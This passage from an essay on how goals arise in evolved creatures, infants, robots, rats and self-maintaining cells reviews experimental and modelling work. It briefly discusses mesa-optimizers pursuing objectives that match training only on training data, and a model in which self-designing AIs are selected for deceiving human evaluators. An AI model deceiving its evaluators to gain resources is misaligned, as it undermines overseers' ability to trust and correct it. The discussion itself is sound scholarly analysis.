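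Selection can also favour internal signals of need. *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* compares simulated populations whose networks received inputs from internal "motivations" with populations whose networks did not. When food was very scarce, both died out. When the supply was moderate, only the populations with motivations survived. When food was plentiful, both survived, but the populations with motivations grew larger. Such a signal indicates a lack but does not represent the outcome that would end it, so it is not yet a represented goal.

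Evolved creatures can still represent goals. A woman who plans to have three children represents that outcome, and her plan may well guide what she does for years. But it is one goal among many, and she can drop it. Natural selection produced creatures that can represent goals, but it did not make reproductive success, the criterion for selection, the goal they represent.

### Evolution as an analogy for AI training

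AI researchers often use human evolution as a warning about training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the usual version, in which training adjusts a network's parameters to minimise a loss. A network that must handle many different inputs can do better by searching for good answers itself, for example by planning, than by memorising them. Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective has to agree with the training loss only on the training data, just as human desires had to promote reproduction only in the environment where humans evolved.

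The analogy holds best here because evolution and training both select for what a system does in the situations it meets, and different mechanisms can do equally well in those situations. Seth's robots are a clearer example than humans because he could compare their mechanisms directly. In the normal arena, the scores did not show which robots used the light and which only turned at walls.

Critics think the analogy fails because evolution and training change different things. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. The genome influences how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person's values then develop from experience. Someone who loves ice cream, for example, learned to love it by eating it. Training, by contrast, adjusts the network's own connections. On this view, training is more like the learning a person does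 in a lifetime.

This is a good objection to the human example, but it applies less well to the Khepera. Its genome consisted of its network's settings, and the robot learned nothing during its life. Selection acted on the network itself and still produced a robot that stayed beside a lamp until its battery ran out. But the network was tiny, and one robot is weak evidence of what large networks will come to pursue. We would need separate evidence to know whether networks trained by reward go wrong in the same way.

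The two processes also search differently. Mutations are random and most bring no improvement, whereas standard training calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce the error. This makes training far more efficient, but it still relies only on the error on the training examples. If two mechanisms do equally well on all of them, the error doesn't favour the one the designers intended, although the training method may favour one for other reasons, such as simplicity.

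A third difference is that developers can inspect a system, change its training and try again, which nobody did for our ancestors. Floreano's results support the critics on this point. After moving the lamp, he let evolution continue from the last generation, and within about 20 generations the best robots performed as well as before. The original run had lasted 240 generations. When he later moved the lamp back, the best robots' performance fell very little. The robots adapted quickly once selection took place with the lamp in its new position, but a developer has to discover that a system relies on a cue like the lamp before correcting it.

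The comparison may change again if AI systems begin to design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) replaces random mutation with a tree of designs that AI systems choose, while humans decide which systems get resources. In this model, selection favours deception as well as ability if deceiving the human evaluators brings a system more resources than its abilities alone would.

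## How infants come to reach and kick with a purpose

The evolved robot's network stayed the same throughout its life, whereas a baby goes from waving its arms to picking up toys within months. Psychologists can therefore watch purposeful behaviour develop in one individual. Some of their best evidence is an error infants make when searching for a hidden toy. An experimenter hides the toy under a lid at place A, waits three to five seconds and lets the infant reach for it. After the infant has found it there a few times, the experimenter hides it under another lid at B while the infant watches. Most infants aged eight to ten months then reach for A again. After their first birthday they usually search at B.

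Longo and Bertenthal (2006) cite experiments in which infants made this A-not-B error with transparent covers, and even when the experimenter hid nothing and only drew attention to one of the lids. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who described the error, thought that younger infants did not yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. But a false belief about a hidden toy does not easily explain why infants reached for a lid when no toy was hidden.

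### A reach as a peak of activity

*Moving Toward a Grand Theory of Development* (Spencer, Clearfield and colleagues, 2006) traces the work of the American psychologist Esther Thelen from infants' stepping to their reaching and then to embodied cognition. Newborns make stepping movements when held upright, but they stop at about two months. Thelen found that older infants stepped again with their legs in water, which suggests that their legs had become too heavy for their muscles.

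Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explained the A-not-B error in a similar spirit. Their model contains no beliefs about objects. It consists of a "field" of possible reaching directions, each with a level of activity that changes as the infant looks, remembers and moves. Without its random noise, and in slightly simplified notation, the equation is:

τ × ∂u(x,t)/∂t = −u(x,t) + h + L(x) + C(x,t) + M(x) + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′,t)) dx′

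- u(x,t) is the activity of the plan to reach in direction x at time t, and ∂u/∂t is how fast it is changing.
- τ sets the pace. The larger it is, the more slowly activity changes.
- −u makes activity fade when its input stops, and h is the resting level it fades to.
- L is the constant input from the two lids, which are there to reach for.
- C is the brief input from seeing the toy go under one of them.
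- M is the memory of earlier reaches, which grows from trial to trial.
- The integral adds up the influence of all the other directions x′. The function f is close to 0 where activity is low and close to 1 where it is high, so only strongly active directions count. The weight w is positive between neighbouring directions and negative between distant ones. A strong peak can therefore keep itself going and suppress its rivals.

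In an invented example of a B trial, each lid adds 2 units of activity above the resting level, and the memory of earlier reaches adds 1 more at A. Hiding the toy at B adds 4 units there, which halve every second in a young infant. B leads by 6 to 3 at first and by 4 to 3 after one second. After two seconds the two places are equal, and after three seconds A leads by 3 to 2.5. The experimenter then pushes the box within reach, which raises activity everywhere. A crosses the threshold first and suppresses B, so the infant reaches for A.

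The same infant would have searched correctly after one second, and real infants succeed when there is no delay. In an older infant, neighbouring directions interact strongly enough for the peak at B to sustain itself, so the infant searches at B after any delay.

When the competition between locations A and B is close, noise sometimes sends the reach to the wrong one. In *Dynamic Field Theory A not B*, Schöner reports that about 22% of infants' reaches on A trials went to B, compared with 18% of the model's. Each of these reaches leaves a memory at B, which makes the infant more likely to reach there again on later A trials and to search correctly on the B trial.

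Schöner also describes a wheeled robot that ran the model with coloured targets in place of lids. The experimenters made the robot "older" by raising the model's resting level, which strengthens the interaction. A fairly young robot turned correctly when there was no delay, did no better than chance after two seconds and went back to A after three. The oldest was still correct after eleven seconds.

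Thelen and her colleagues' model has no object concept, but it still has a goal. The winning peak represents a direction and steers the hand there, so shifting the peak would send the hand elsewhere. This goal is about as explicit as the angle and distance stored in Brooks's robot Allen, but it is a goal for the movement, and nothing in the equation represents having the toy.

### Standing up, and heavier arms

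If the memory of earlier reaches is a memory of particular movements, changing the body should weaken it. *Cognition as a dynamic system* (Smith, 2005) describes two tests of this. In one, infants sat for the A trials, then an adult stood them up to watch the toy go under the lid at B, and they stayed standing while they waited and searched. Even eight-month-olds then searched correctly, while other distractions did not help. In the example above, standing up removes A's extra unit, so B wins after three seconds by 2.5 to 2.

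In the other test, experimenters added or removed weights on the infants' wrists after the A trials. The infants again searched correctly, as if they were two or three months older. The manuscript on this experiment was still in preparation when Smith reported the result, so the posture result is firmer.

In *Postural change effects on infants' AB task performance*, Lew, Hopkins and colleagues (2007) tested what causes the posture effect. When they stood infants up and raised the table with them, keeping the lids in the same place relative to the hand, the infants did as poorly as usual. Infants succeeded only if they stood up and the table stayed where it was. Lew and her colleagues concluded that the error comes from planning the reach, not from the muscles that carry it out.

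This finding is hard to reconcile with the effect of the wrist weights, which change the force a reach needs but not where the lids are. The plan may take the arm's weight into account, or heavy arms may help by slowing a hasty child down. A different task provides some support for the second idea. Arterberry, Hespos and Herth (2017), in *Integration of Thought and Action*, tested 35 two-year-olds, about half of them wearing weights, on a task in which the object moves out of sight between hiding places. The weights improved the children's searching, but only after a first attempt. Those children had not practised with light arms before switching to heavy ones, so a mismatch with remembered movements does not explain the benefit.

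### Weak memory, strong habits and a friendly experimenter

Since the 1980s, the psychologist Adele Diamond had attributed the error to infants' trouble with keeping the new hiding place in mind and with holding back a reach that has just worked. Adults have the second problem too. Diamond gives the example of someone who goes to the phone reminding herself of a friend's new number and then dials the old one. Occasionally an infant looks at B while reaching for A, as if it remembered the new place but could not hold back the old reach. Monkeys with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex also fail the task under much the same conditions as infants.

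*Looking closely at infants' performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task*, Diamond's reply to Thelen's group, reports that infants make the error just as often when they have only watched the experimenter find the toy at A as when they have reached there themselves. Longo and Bertenthal also found the error in nine-month-olds who had only watched. Seeing a reach may activate the infant's own plan for it, but the memory would then be less tied to arms and muscles than the word "embodied" suggests.

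She also objects that Thelen's group used brown lids 12.5 centimetres apart on a brown box, and gave four training trials and then six trials at A. Other laboratories usually make the covers conspicuous, put them nearly 30 centimetres apart and give one or two trials at A. Within that usual range, she says, the number of reaches to A makes no difference. The model may therefore fit an unusually confusing version of the experiment better than the ordinary one.

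József Topál, György Gergely and colleagues (2008) suspected that the experimenter's manner caused the errors. In the usual procedure she smiles, makes eye contact and talks to the infant while hiding the toy, and the infant may take this as a lesson about where such toys belong. When she hid the toy without these signals, errors among ten-month-olds fell from 81% to 41%. The drop is large, but 41% is still a high error rate if the signals are the cause. Supporters of the field model replied that it can accommodate the result, because the signals also change what infants attend to and remember.

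Two findings still favour Thelen's approach. The first is that standing up helps infants avoid the error when other distractions do not. A general account of memory and inhibition does not predict this, though one can add afterwards that the old habit is weaker in a new posture. The second is from Clearfield and Diedrich (2006), who tested infants every month. The infants searched correctly at five months and began to make the error only at seven and eight. If immature memory and inhibition were the whole explanation, the youngest should do worst. On the dynamic account, a beginner's reaches vary too much to leave a strong memory of any one place, so the error is a sign that reaching has become more stable.

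Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, question whether the model itself is embodied, and they have a point, since its equation describes no arm, muscles or joints. The body enters the model through the assumption that memories of reaching depend on posture. Diamond notes that the model's two main requirements, remembering the target and overcoming the last movement, correspond directly to her own. The remaining disagreement is about how closely the remembered plan is tied to the body, and the raised-table result suggests that it is tied to where things are relative to the hand.

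### A ribbon between foot and toy

Infants seem able to produce effects on purpose well before they can reach. In an experiment that Carolyn and David Rovee introduced in 1969, a ribbon ties an infant's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that every kick moves the mobile. Infants of two or three months soon kick much more, but not if an experimenter moves the mobile regardless of their kicks.

Thelen (1994) varied the task by joining three-month-olds' ankles with soft elastic, so that kicking with both legs at once became the easier way to move the mobile. The infants shifted towards kicking this way. They got the same result with a different movement, which is close to what goal-directed behaviour requires.

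Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, recorded the motion of both the mobile and the baby. They studied infants aged three to four months (16 of them, according to the science magazine Cosmos). Kicking moved the mobile only when the ribbon connected it to the baby's foot. With the foot connected, some infants' movement rate rose abruptly. They also often stopped kicking and waited for the mobile to come to rest before starting again.

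Scott Kelso, the senior researcher, studies how patterns form in physical and living systems without anything directing them. Kelso (2016) wrote that such systems contain no intention or purpose, though they can appear to be directed towards an end. He therefore has to explain how a baby comes to have a purpose, and he proposes that it happens through positive feedback. A chance kick moves the toy, the toy's movement excites the baby, and the baby kicks more. Foot and toy move more and more in step until, at some critical level, the baby notices that it is making the toy move and starts to kick deliberately. Sloan and colleagues conclude that agency "can take the form of a punctuated self-organizing process" in which baby and toy both take part.

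The data support the first half of this story better than the second. More kicking shows that the infants are sensitive to the link between foot and mobile, but ordinary reward learning, which strengthens whatever movement came just before something pleasant, would also produce more kicking. The pauses are more interesting because, as Sloan argues in Florida Atlantic University's *That A-Ha Moment*, babies who merely responded to the mobile's motion would kick more while it moved. But a baby might also go still to watch something interesting, or to rest.

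It is also hard to establish that the change is sudden. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2022), in *Dynamics of Agency Formation*, calculated each infant's movement rate over one-minute windows and found where it rose most steeply. In one infant, this point came 83 seconds before the rate reached its maximum. The infants fell into three groups, and those with earlier peaks generally had steeper ones. But every record has a steepest point, even if the infant has noticed nothing, and a one-minute window blurs the timing of an insight that takes a second.

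A preliminary follow-up, *Coordination dynamics meets active inference and artificial intelligence*, used machine learning to classify the babies' movements and found that the ribbon changed them most where it was attached, which general excitement would not explain. This is far from establishing Kelso's claim, in Florida Atlantic University's *Eureka! Groundbreaking Study Uncovers Origin of 'Conscious Awareness'*, that movement and stillness together constitute the baby's awareness that it can make things happen, because no measurement in the experiment gives direct evidence about awareness.

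It is also unclear where the agency lies once the session ends. Later work by Carolyn Rovee-Collier (formerly Rovee) showed that three-month-olds who return about a week later kick vigorously at the sight of the same mobile, before anyone attaches the ribbon. They had learned something from the coupling and retained it between sessions. An obvious next step would be to train infants, then make the mobile dull and see whether they stop kicking for it.

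### Seeing goals in other people's actions

Researchers have also studied how infants understand other people's goals. Amanda Woodward (1998) showed six-month-olds a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the original toy. They had apparently registered which toy the person was reaching for, and not just where the hand went.

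Gergely, Csibra and colleagues (1995) asked whether infants also expect an agent's goal to explain the route it takes. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe a version in which an agent goes round an obstacle to reach a target, and the experimenter then removes the obstacle. Infants look longer if the agent repeats the detour than if it goes straight to the target, as though the detour no longer made sense. In a control condition, the obstacle had never been in the way, so the original detour was already pointless.

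Woodward's method has given consistent results in many laboratories, but it is hard to tell from how long an infant looks why it does so. Tests of where infants look *next* have given less evidence that they track goals. In a replication across several laboratories, Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) found that infants expected a moving agent to take its old path, even when its old target had moved. Infants may be surprised by a change of goal without being able to use the goal to predict an action in progress.

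Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham (2005) gave three-month-olds mittens that stuck to toys, so that babies who could not yet grasp could pick things up. Babies who played with the mittens before taking a test like Woodward's responded to the goal in the test, but those who took the test first did not. This is good evidence that infants' own experience of acting helps them to interpret action, although Shari Liu and colleagues (2019) later got some of the same responses from three-month-olds without training.

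These infants are all ascribing goals to others, so different evidence is needed to show that a represented outcome steers their own movements. Peter Willatts (1999) put a toy out of reach on the far end of a cloth. By eight months, infants pulled the cloth while watching the toy and then picked the toy up, and they were less likely to do this if the cloth was empty. A habit of pulling cloths would not easily explain this difference.

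Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson (2008) gave older children an intervention test. They taught the children to touch pictures on a screen to play different cartoon clips, then showed them one clip until they were bored with it. Children over two then touched the picture for that clip less often. Younger ones largely carried on as before, as an animal does when it acts from habit. The younger children may have had no goal in the strict sense, or a goal that did not yet control their hand movements.

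An infant can have a goal but lack the motor control to achieve it. Five-month-olds can pick up a block on its own but fail if it is on top of a slightly larger one. Psychologists used to think that the infants did not understand that the upper block was a separate object. Diamond and Lee (2000) tested that explanation in *Inability of Five-Month-Old Infants to Retrieve a Contiguous Object*, with twelve infants at five months and twelve at seven. Diamond attributes the failure to imprecise aim and a grasp reflex, which closes the hand on whatever it touches first.

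### Robots that set their own targets

A robot arm faces a problem like the infant's. It has to learn which joint angles will put its hand in a given place. It could try random angles and record where the hand goes, but an arm with ten joints and ten settings per joint has ten billion combinations, many of which put the hand in the same place.

Matthias Rolf, Jochen Steil and Michael Gienger (2010) proposed *goal babbling* instead. The robot picks a place, tries to reach it using what it already knows plus a little random variation, and learns from where its hand ends up. It needs only one good way of reaching each place. Rolf and his colleagues later used the method on simulated arms with up to 50 joints. They were partly inspired by newborns, who move an arm towards an object they are looking at, months before they can grasp it.

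The learner must still choose which target to try next. Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (2013) had robots favour targets on which their success was changing fastest. This is a form of *intrinsic motivation*, because the robot is rewarded for learning rather than for completing an assigned task. Suppose that over the last fifty attempts a robot's success rate has gone from 95% to 96% on near targets, from 40% to 60% on mid-range ones and from 0% to 1% on distant ones. It will mostly practise the mid-range targets until they become easy or it stops improving. The robots learned in this way to reach, walk on four legs and place the float of a fishing rod.

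Infants may choose in a similar way. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found that seven- and eight-month-olds looked away soonest from sequences of events that were very predictable or very surprising. This finding does not show that infants set themselves targets by the same rule, because it concerns only what they watch.

The robots' targets are explicit goals, but the designer does not pick which target a robot pursues at a given moment, and two identical robots can end up practising different things because of chance differences early on. The designer wrote the rule that favours progress, and usually also decided what could count as a target, such as positions of the hand or of the float. Alexandre Péré and colleagues (2018) let the system decide part of what could count as a target. Their system first learned a compact way to describe images of how objects in its surroundings could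 move, and then chose its targets from those descriptions.

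## How experiments on rats detect a represented goal

The cartoon test that Klossek, Russell and Dickinson gave to children is based on one that psychologists developed with rats around 1980. Psychologists had argued for decades by then about why a rat presses a lever for food. On one account, food strengthens a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, and the rat need not know what pressing achieves. On the other, the rat expects food and presses to get it. Both accounts predict that rewarded rats will press more, so psychologists could not tell from ordinary training which was right.

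### Spoiling the food

*Outcome devaluation* separates the two accounts in three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food, such as sucrose pellets.
2. With no lever available, the experimenter lets the rat eat some pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. After a few rounds the rat avoids the pellets.
3. The lever returns, but pressing it delivers nothing.

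If pressing is only a reaction to the lever, the illness should make no difference, because the rat has never been sick after pressing. A rat that presses less must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. The experimenter withholds food in the last step because unpleasant pellets would punish pressing, and even a rat that didn't know what the lever was for would soon stop.

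A sick rat might also press less because it felt unwell or disliked the box. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ruled this out with a second food, which the rats received whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the other an equally strong aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the first group pressed less than the second.

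The rat may have to discover that it no longer likes the food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats that had been sick once after drinking sugar water pressed a lever less only if they tasted the sugar water again before the test. Robert Rescorla found that rats responded less even without this second taste. To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar water. Half became sick immediately after drinking it, and half six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the drink. The next day, the rats that had become sick immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, a second taste reduced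 the first action but had no further effect on the second.

Balleine and colleagues concluded that the action closest to the food depends partly on Pavlovian learning, in which cues that accompany food increase or reduce behaviour regardless of what the behaviour achieves. A drop in only that action is therefore weaker evidence of a represented goal.

### How an action becomes a habit

Christopher Adams's first attempt at the test, in 1980, failed because the rats kept pressing the lever for pellets they would no longer eat. He suspected that they had practised too much. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes the experiments he published in 1982 to test this. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, at one pellet per press, and half of each group then acquired an aversion to the pellets. After 100 pellets, the rats with the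 aversion pressed significantly less than those without it. After 500, the two halves pressed at similar rates. When the lever delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion reduced their pressing in both groups, which showed that the heavily trained rats had acquired the aversion too.

Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour a *goal-directed action* and the second a *habit*. Biologists use "goal-directed" in this stricter sense for animal minds, and they apply it to a particular behaviour rather than the whole animal. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013), rats kept pressing the lever for food that had made them sick, but they visited the food tray less often.

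Repetition alone does not produce a habit. Adams had other rats press about 500 times for only 100 pellets. Rats that did this over two days still responded to devaluation, while those that took ten days did not. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it does and how much it gets. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate and receives food at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed less. Rats also form habits sooner when food becomes available about once a minute than when one press in ten brings food on average. Pressing faster gains a rat very little on the first schedule, but on the second a rat that presses twice as fast eats twice as much.

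Dickinson's explanation may also account for contrary results from Ruth Colwill and Rescorla, who found that rats trained with several actions and several foods remained sensitive to devaluation after long training. Rats that switch between actions keep experiencing what happens when they don't perform one of them.

The shift has been much harder to show in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had volunteers press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days carried on. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) failed to produce habits through longer training in five experiments, and a joint study by four laboratories (Pool and colleagues, 2022) found no clear effect of training either. People may form habits but usually override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019)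 had volunteers practise pressing a particular key for each symbol, then changed some of the pairings. Well-practised volunteers tended to press the old key when they had to answer within a fraction of a second, but pressed the correct one when they had a little more time.

### Breaking the link, and damaging the brain

A companion to the devaluation test changes whether the action produces the food, rather than what the food is worth to the rat. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) trained rats to press two levers for pellets, then began delivering sugar water at random times, about every 30 seconds on average. Pressing one of the levers now delayed the sugar water, although both levers still produced pellets. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press that lever less than the other. Rats that had earned 360 on each pressed both levers at similar rates, even though they got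 less sugar water as a result.

Brain damage can remove either habitual or goal-directed control and leave the other. Much of this work concerns the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select movements. Henry Yin and colleagues trained rats for long enough to form a habit. Rats with damage to the outer part of this region still pressed less after devaluation, as if they had had little training. Rats with damage to the back of the inner part ignored both devaluation and changes in what their presses produced. General clumsiness or poor learning would not explain why the first injury abolishes habits and the second abolishes goal-directed actions.

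Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found a similar division in the frontal cortex. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area acted from habit even after little training, and rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area remained goal-directed even after extensive training. Coutureau and Killcross also temporarily switched off the infralimbic area in rats that already had a habit, and the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. They must still have known what the lever produced, even when this knowledge didn't influence their pressing. A failed devaluation test is therefore ambiguous, since the animal may represent the outcome without using it. The experiments show which areas each kind of control needs, but not where the brain stores knowledge of the outcome.

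### Stored values and searched models

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) expressed the distinction in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from rewards. *Model-free* control stores one number for each action, based on the rewards that have followed it. *Model-based* control stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and uses both to work out the best action at the time of choice. AIXI is an extreme model-based agent, since it searches every possible future.

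Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets, worth 8 to it, or pull a chain for sugar water, worth 5. A simple model-free learner updates an action's value each time it takes that action:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value)

After long training, the lever's value is 8 and the chain's is 5, so the learner prefers the lever. Illness then lowers the pellets' worth to −2.

A model-based learner predicts that the lever will deliver pellets, which are now worth −2. The chain still leads to something worth 5, so it pulls the chain on its first choice. The model-free learner has not pressed the lever since the illness, so its stored value for the lever is still 8, and it presses. With no food in the test, each press counts as a reward of 0, and the value falls to 7.2, then 6.5, and drops below 5 after five presses. The same would happen if the pellets were still good, so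 devaluation makes no difference to its behaviour in this test. Once the lever delivers the bad pellets again, each press counts as −2, and the value falls from 8 to below 5 in four presses. In Adams's heavily trained rats, too, the illness made no difference to pressing until the pellets came back.

The model-free learner's 8 does not encode what the lever produces. Food was the selection criterion that shaped the habit, but nothing in the learner represents food. The model-based learner has a represented goal because it has a separate entry for pellets, and changing that entry redirects its behaviour. However, searching its model takes time and memory, especially when outcomes lie many steps ahead. A stored value is quick to use and works well as long as nothing changes.

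A learner can pass the devaluation test without a search, however. In 1993 Dayan described a learner that stores how often each action eventually leads to each outcome, and multiplies this by the outcome's current value. In a maze, it would immediately avoid a route to spoiled food, but if someone moved a wall, it would need new trips to correct its predictions. The rat experiments are therefore better evidence that rats represent outcomes than that they plan.

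### Neurons that track progress

Recordings from single neurons can show more directly what an animal's brain represents on the way to a goal. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice in a maze of nine platforms. Four platforms gave water, but only in a fixed order, and the sequence then repeated. After practising one set of four platforms, the mice moved on to another, and most worked through 40 sets. With experience, they often went straight from the fourth platform back to the first on their first round of a new set, before they had made that trip. They had evidently learned that every task was a loop of four.

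El-Gaby and colleagues recorded from the medial frontal cortex, mostly in the prelimbic area, in seven of the mice. About 74% of the neurons responded to how far the mouse had got towards the next reward, wherever the reward was. If one of these neurons fires six seconds into a nine-second trip, it would fire ten seconds into a fifteen-second trip, because both moments are two thirds of the way through.

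Rajcic and Søgaard cite this result to support their view that goals need not be inside an agent. They argue that the mice need not represent a goal explicitly, because representing their progress through the task is enough to direct them. The progress signal alone does not explicitly represent a goal, since it is the same for every platform. But this also means it cannot determine which way the mouse should turn, so something else has to specify the destination.

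Some of the progress neurons in the same experiment are a candidate. Each was also tied to a particular step, such as getting water at platform 6, and fired at a fixed point in the loop after it, whatever platforms came in between. When such a neuron was more active than usual at that point, the mouse was more likely to return to the neuron's platform later in the loop, often tens of seconds afterwards. El-Gaby and colleagues still found this effect after accounting for the mouse's choices on the previous ten rounds. They conclude that the neurons together encode the whole route ahead. If so, the mice represent several destinations at once, which counts against Rajcic and Søgaard's reading.

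The evidence for these neurons is less clear than for the progress signal. When the mice moved to a new task, 39% of the relevant neurons fired at the expected point in the loop, compared with 25% by chance. Every reward was the same water, and the researchers never devalued it, so the neurons may represent places without representing what the mice went there to get. El-Gaby and colleagues suggest using light to activate chosen neurons and seeing whether the mouse later goes to the corresponding platform. Until someone tries this intervention, we know that the neurons predict the mouse's choices but not whether they cause them. Researchers face the same problem when they read goals from the activity of artificial networks.

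### The wasp that was said to repeat itself for ever

Someone who saw only Adams's heavily trained rats might conclude that rats never represent what they are working for. Many philosophers and computer scientists have drawn a similar conclusion about the digger wasp. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, and comes back to drag it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she returns it to the entrance and goes in again. One wasp is said to have done this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish", from the wasp's scientific name, *Sphex*, for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and Daniel Dennett retold the story for decades.

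In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the account to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a related wasp, which did the same after four moves on two days and after seven on another. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. He left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

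In the most thorough test, Jane Brockmann (1985) moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different positions. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow every time, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may be useful, since some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow to grasp the prey, and Brockmann thought that going in again helped stop prey getting stuck.

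The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends studied a smaller digger wasp that repeated the routine up to twenty times. Each female looks after several nests at different stages and inspects them before bringing more caterpillars. When Baerends changed the contents of a nest before an inspection, the wasp changed how many caterpillars she brought, sometimes as late as the next day. She can therefore remember the state of several nests, even though she seems mindless at the entrance to one. But unlike Adams, who changed the value of the pellets to his rats, Baerends did not change the value of the caterpillars to the wasp. She may represent a well-fed larva as a goal, or only follow a rule to bring more food to emptier nests.

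## Artificial agents that must keep themselves alive

Outcome devaluation works on a rat because the rat has a body that food can nourish or poison. A robot that collects soda cans, by contrast, runs equally well whether or not it finds any. Some philosophers and biologists conclude that such a robot has no goals of its own, because in their view only a system that has to keep itself in existence can have them. Other researchers have built simulated agents with needs, which makes it possible to examine what a need adds to goal-directed behaviour.

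### The argument from self-maintenance

The argument has four steps:

1. An organism exists only as long as it acts.
2. Some conditions therefore matter to it, because they help or hinder its survival.
3. An agent's own goals come from what matters to it.
4. Nothing matters to a machine that merely receives an objective from someone else, so it has no goals of its own.

*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) begins its argument with the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of organisms that "their activity as such is their being". Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, a cell must keep replacing its molecules or die. In the early 1970s Varela and Humberto Maturana, biologists working in Chile, named this organisation *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A cell's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals together, so neither can last without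 the other.

Sugar illustrates the second step. In physical terms, a sucrose molecule is neither good nor bad. According to Weber and Varela, it becomes food only because a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. They infer that even the simplest organism has a point of view from which some things attract and others repel, and that its purposes are real, not something observers read into it.

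Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and that it has this goal without thought or intention and without anyone giving it one. An algorithm's goals always come from the people who supply its instructions, data and computing environment, even when training makes their influence indirect. Engineers also keep software separate from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, whereas cells have no such separation, since their genes specify the enzymes that read the genes. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, similarly bases agency on autonomy, which he defines as a closed network of processes that depend on one another.

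The first step is sound biology, at least for cells. The second is harder to accept, because "matters" changes its meaning from "affects whether the organism survives" to "is of concern to it". A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it. Jaeger excludes flames because they don't build structures, such as membranes and enzymes, that channel their energy into further building. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that anything is of concern to a cell. Weber and Varela, following Jonas, argue that we know striving from our own experience and recognise it in a bacterium fleeing a harmful chemical. People also recognise striving in robots that push cubes into heaps, so this recognition is weak evidence.

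The third step does not easily explain why some animals die for their young. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring and relatives, but this explanation relies on natural selection, a criterion outside the organism. Weber and Varela also concede that an animal does not produce itself as its cells do, and they trace its autonomy to its nervous system instead. The argument therefore applies least directly to animals, although they have the clearest goals.

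### A bacterium steered by its metabolism

*E. coli* fits Weber and Varela's account poorly, since it swims towards galactose that it cannot use. Its receptors steer it, and its metabolism mostly builds and powers the machinery. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) simulates a simpler cell that is steered by its metabolism.

The cell takes in an energy source and a raw material and turns them into a catalyst, which speeds up the reaction that makes it. The catalyst constantly breaks down, so the cell has to keep making more. This chemistry affects movement only through the amount of catalyst. The more the cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a starving one keeps running until it happens to reach food. The cell has no receptors and does not compare present concentrations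 with past ones.

Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells across a square, and most ended up near the food. They then changed the conditions:

- With a second food spread evenly everywhere, the cells no longer gathered at the first, because they could feed wherever they were.
- When a chemical blocked the use of one of two foods, the cells left that food but stayed at the other.
- The cells moved away from a toxin that they had no means of sensing, because it slowed the reaction that kept them in place.
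- One food attracted only those cells that had already passed through a strip containing an ingredient they needed to use it.

The second result resembles outcome devaluation, but the cells don't need to represent food to produce this result. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less before they had earned any of the devalued food, whereas the simulated cells leave only after their own reaction has slowed.

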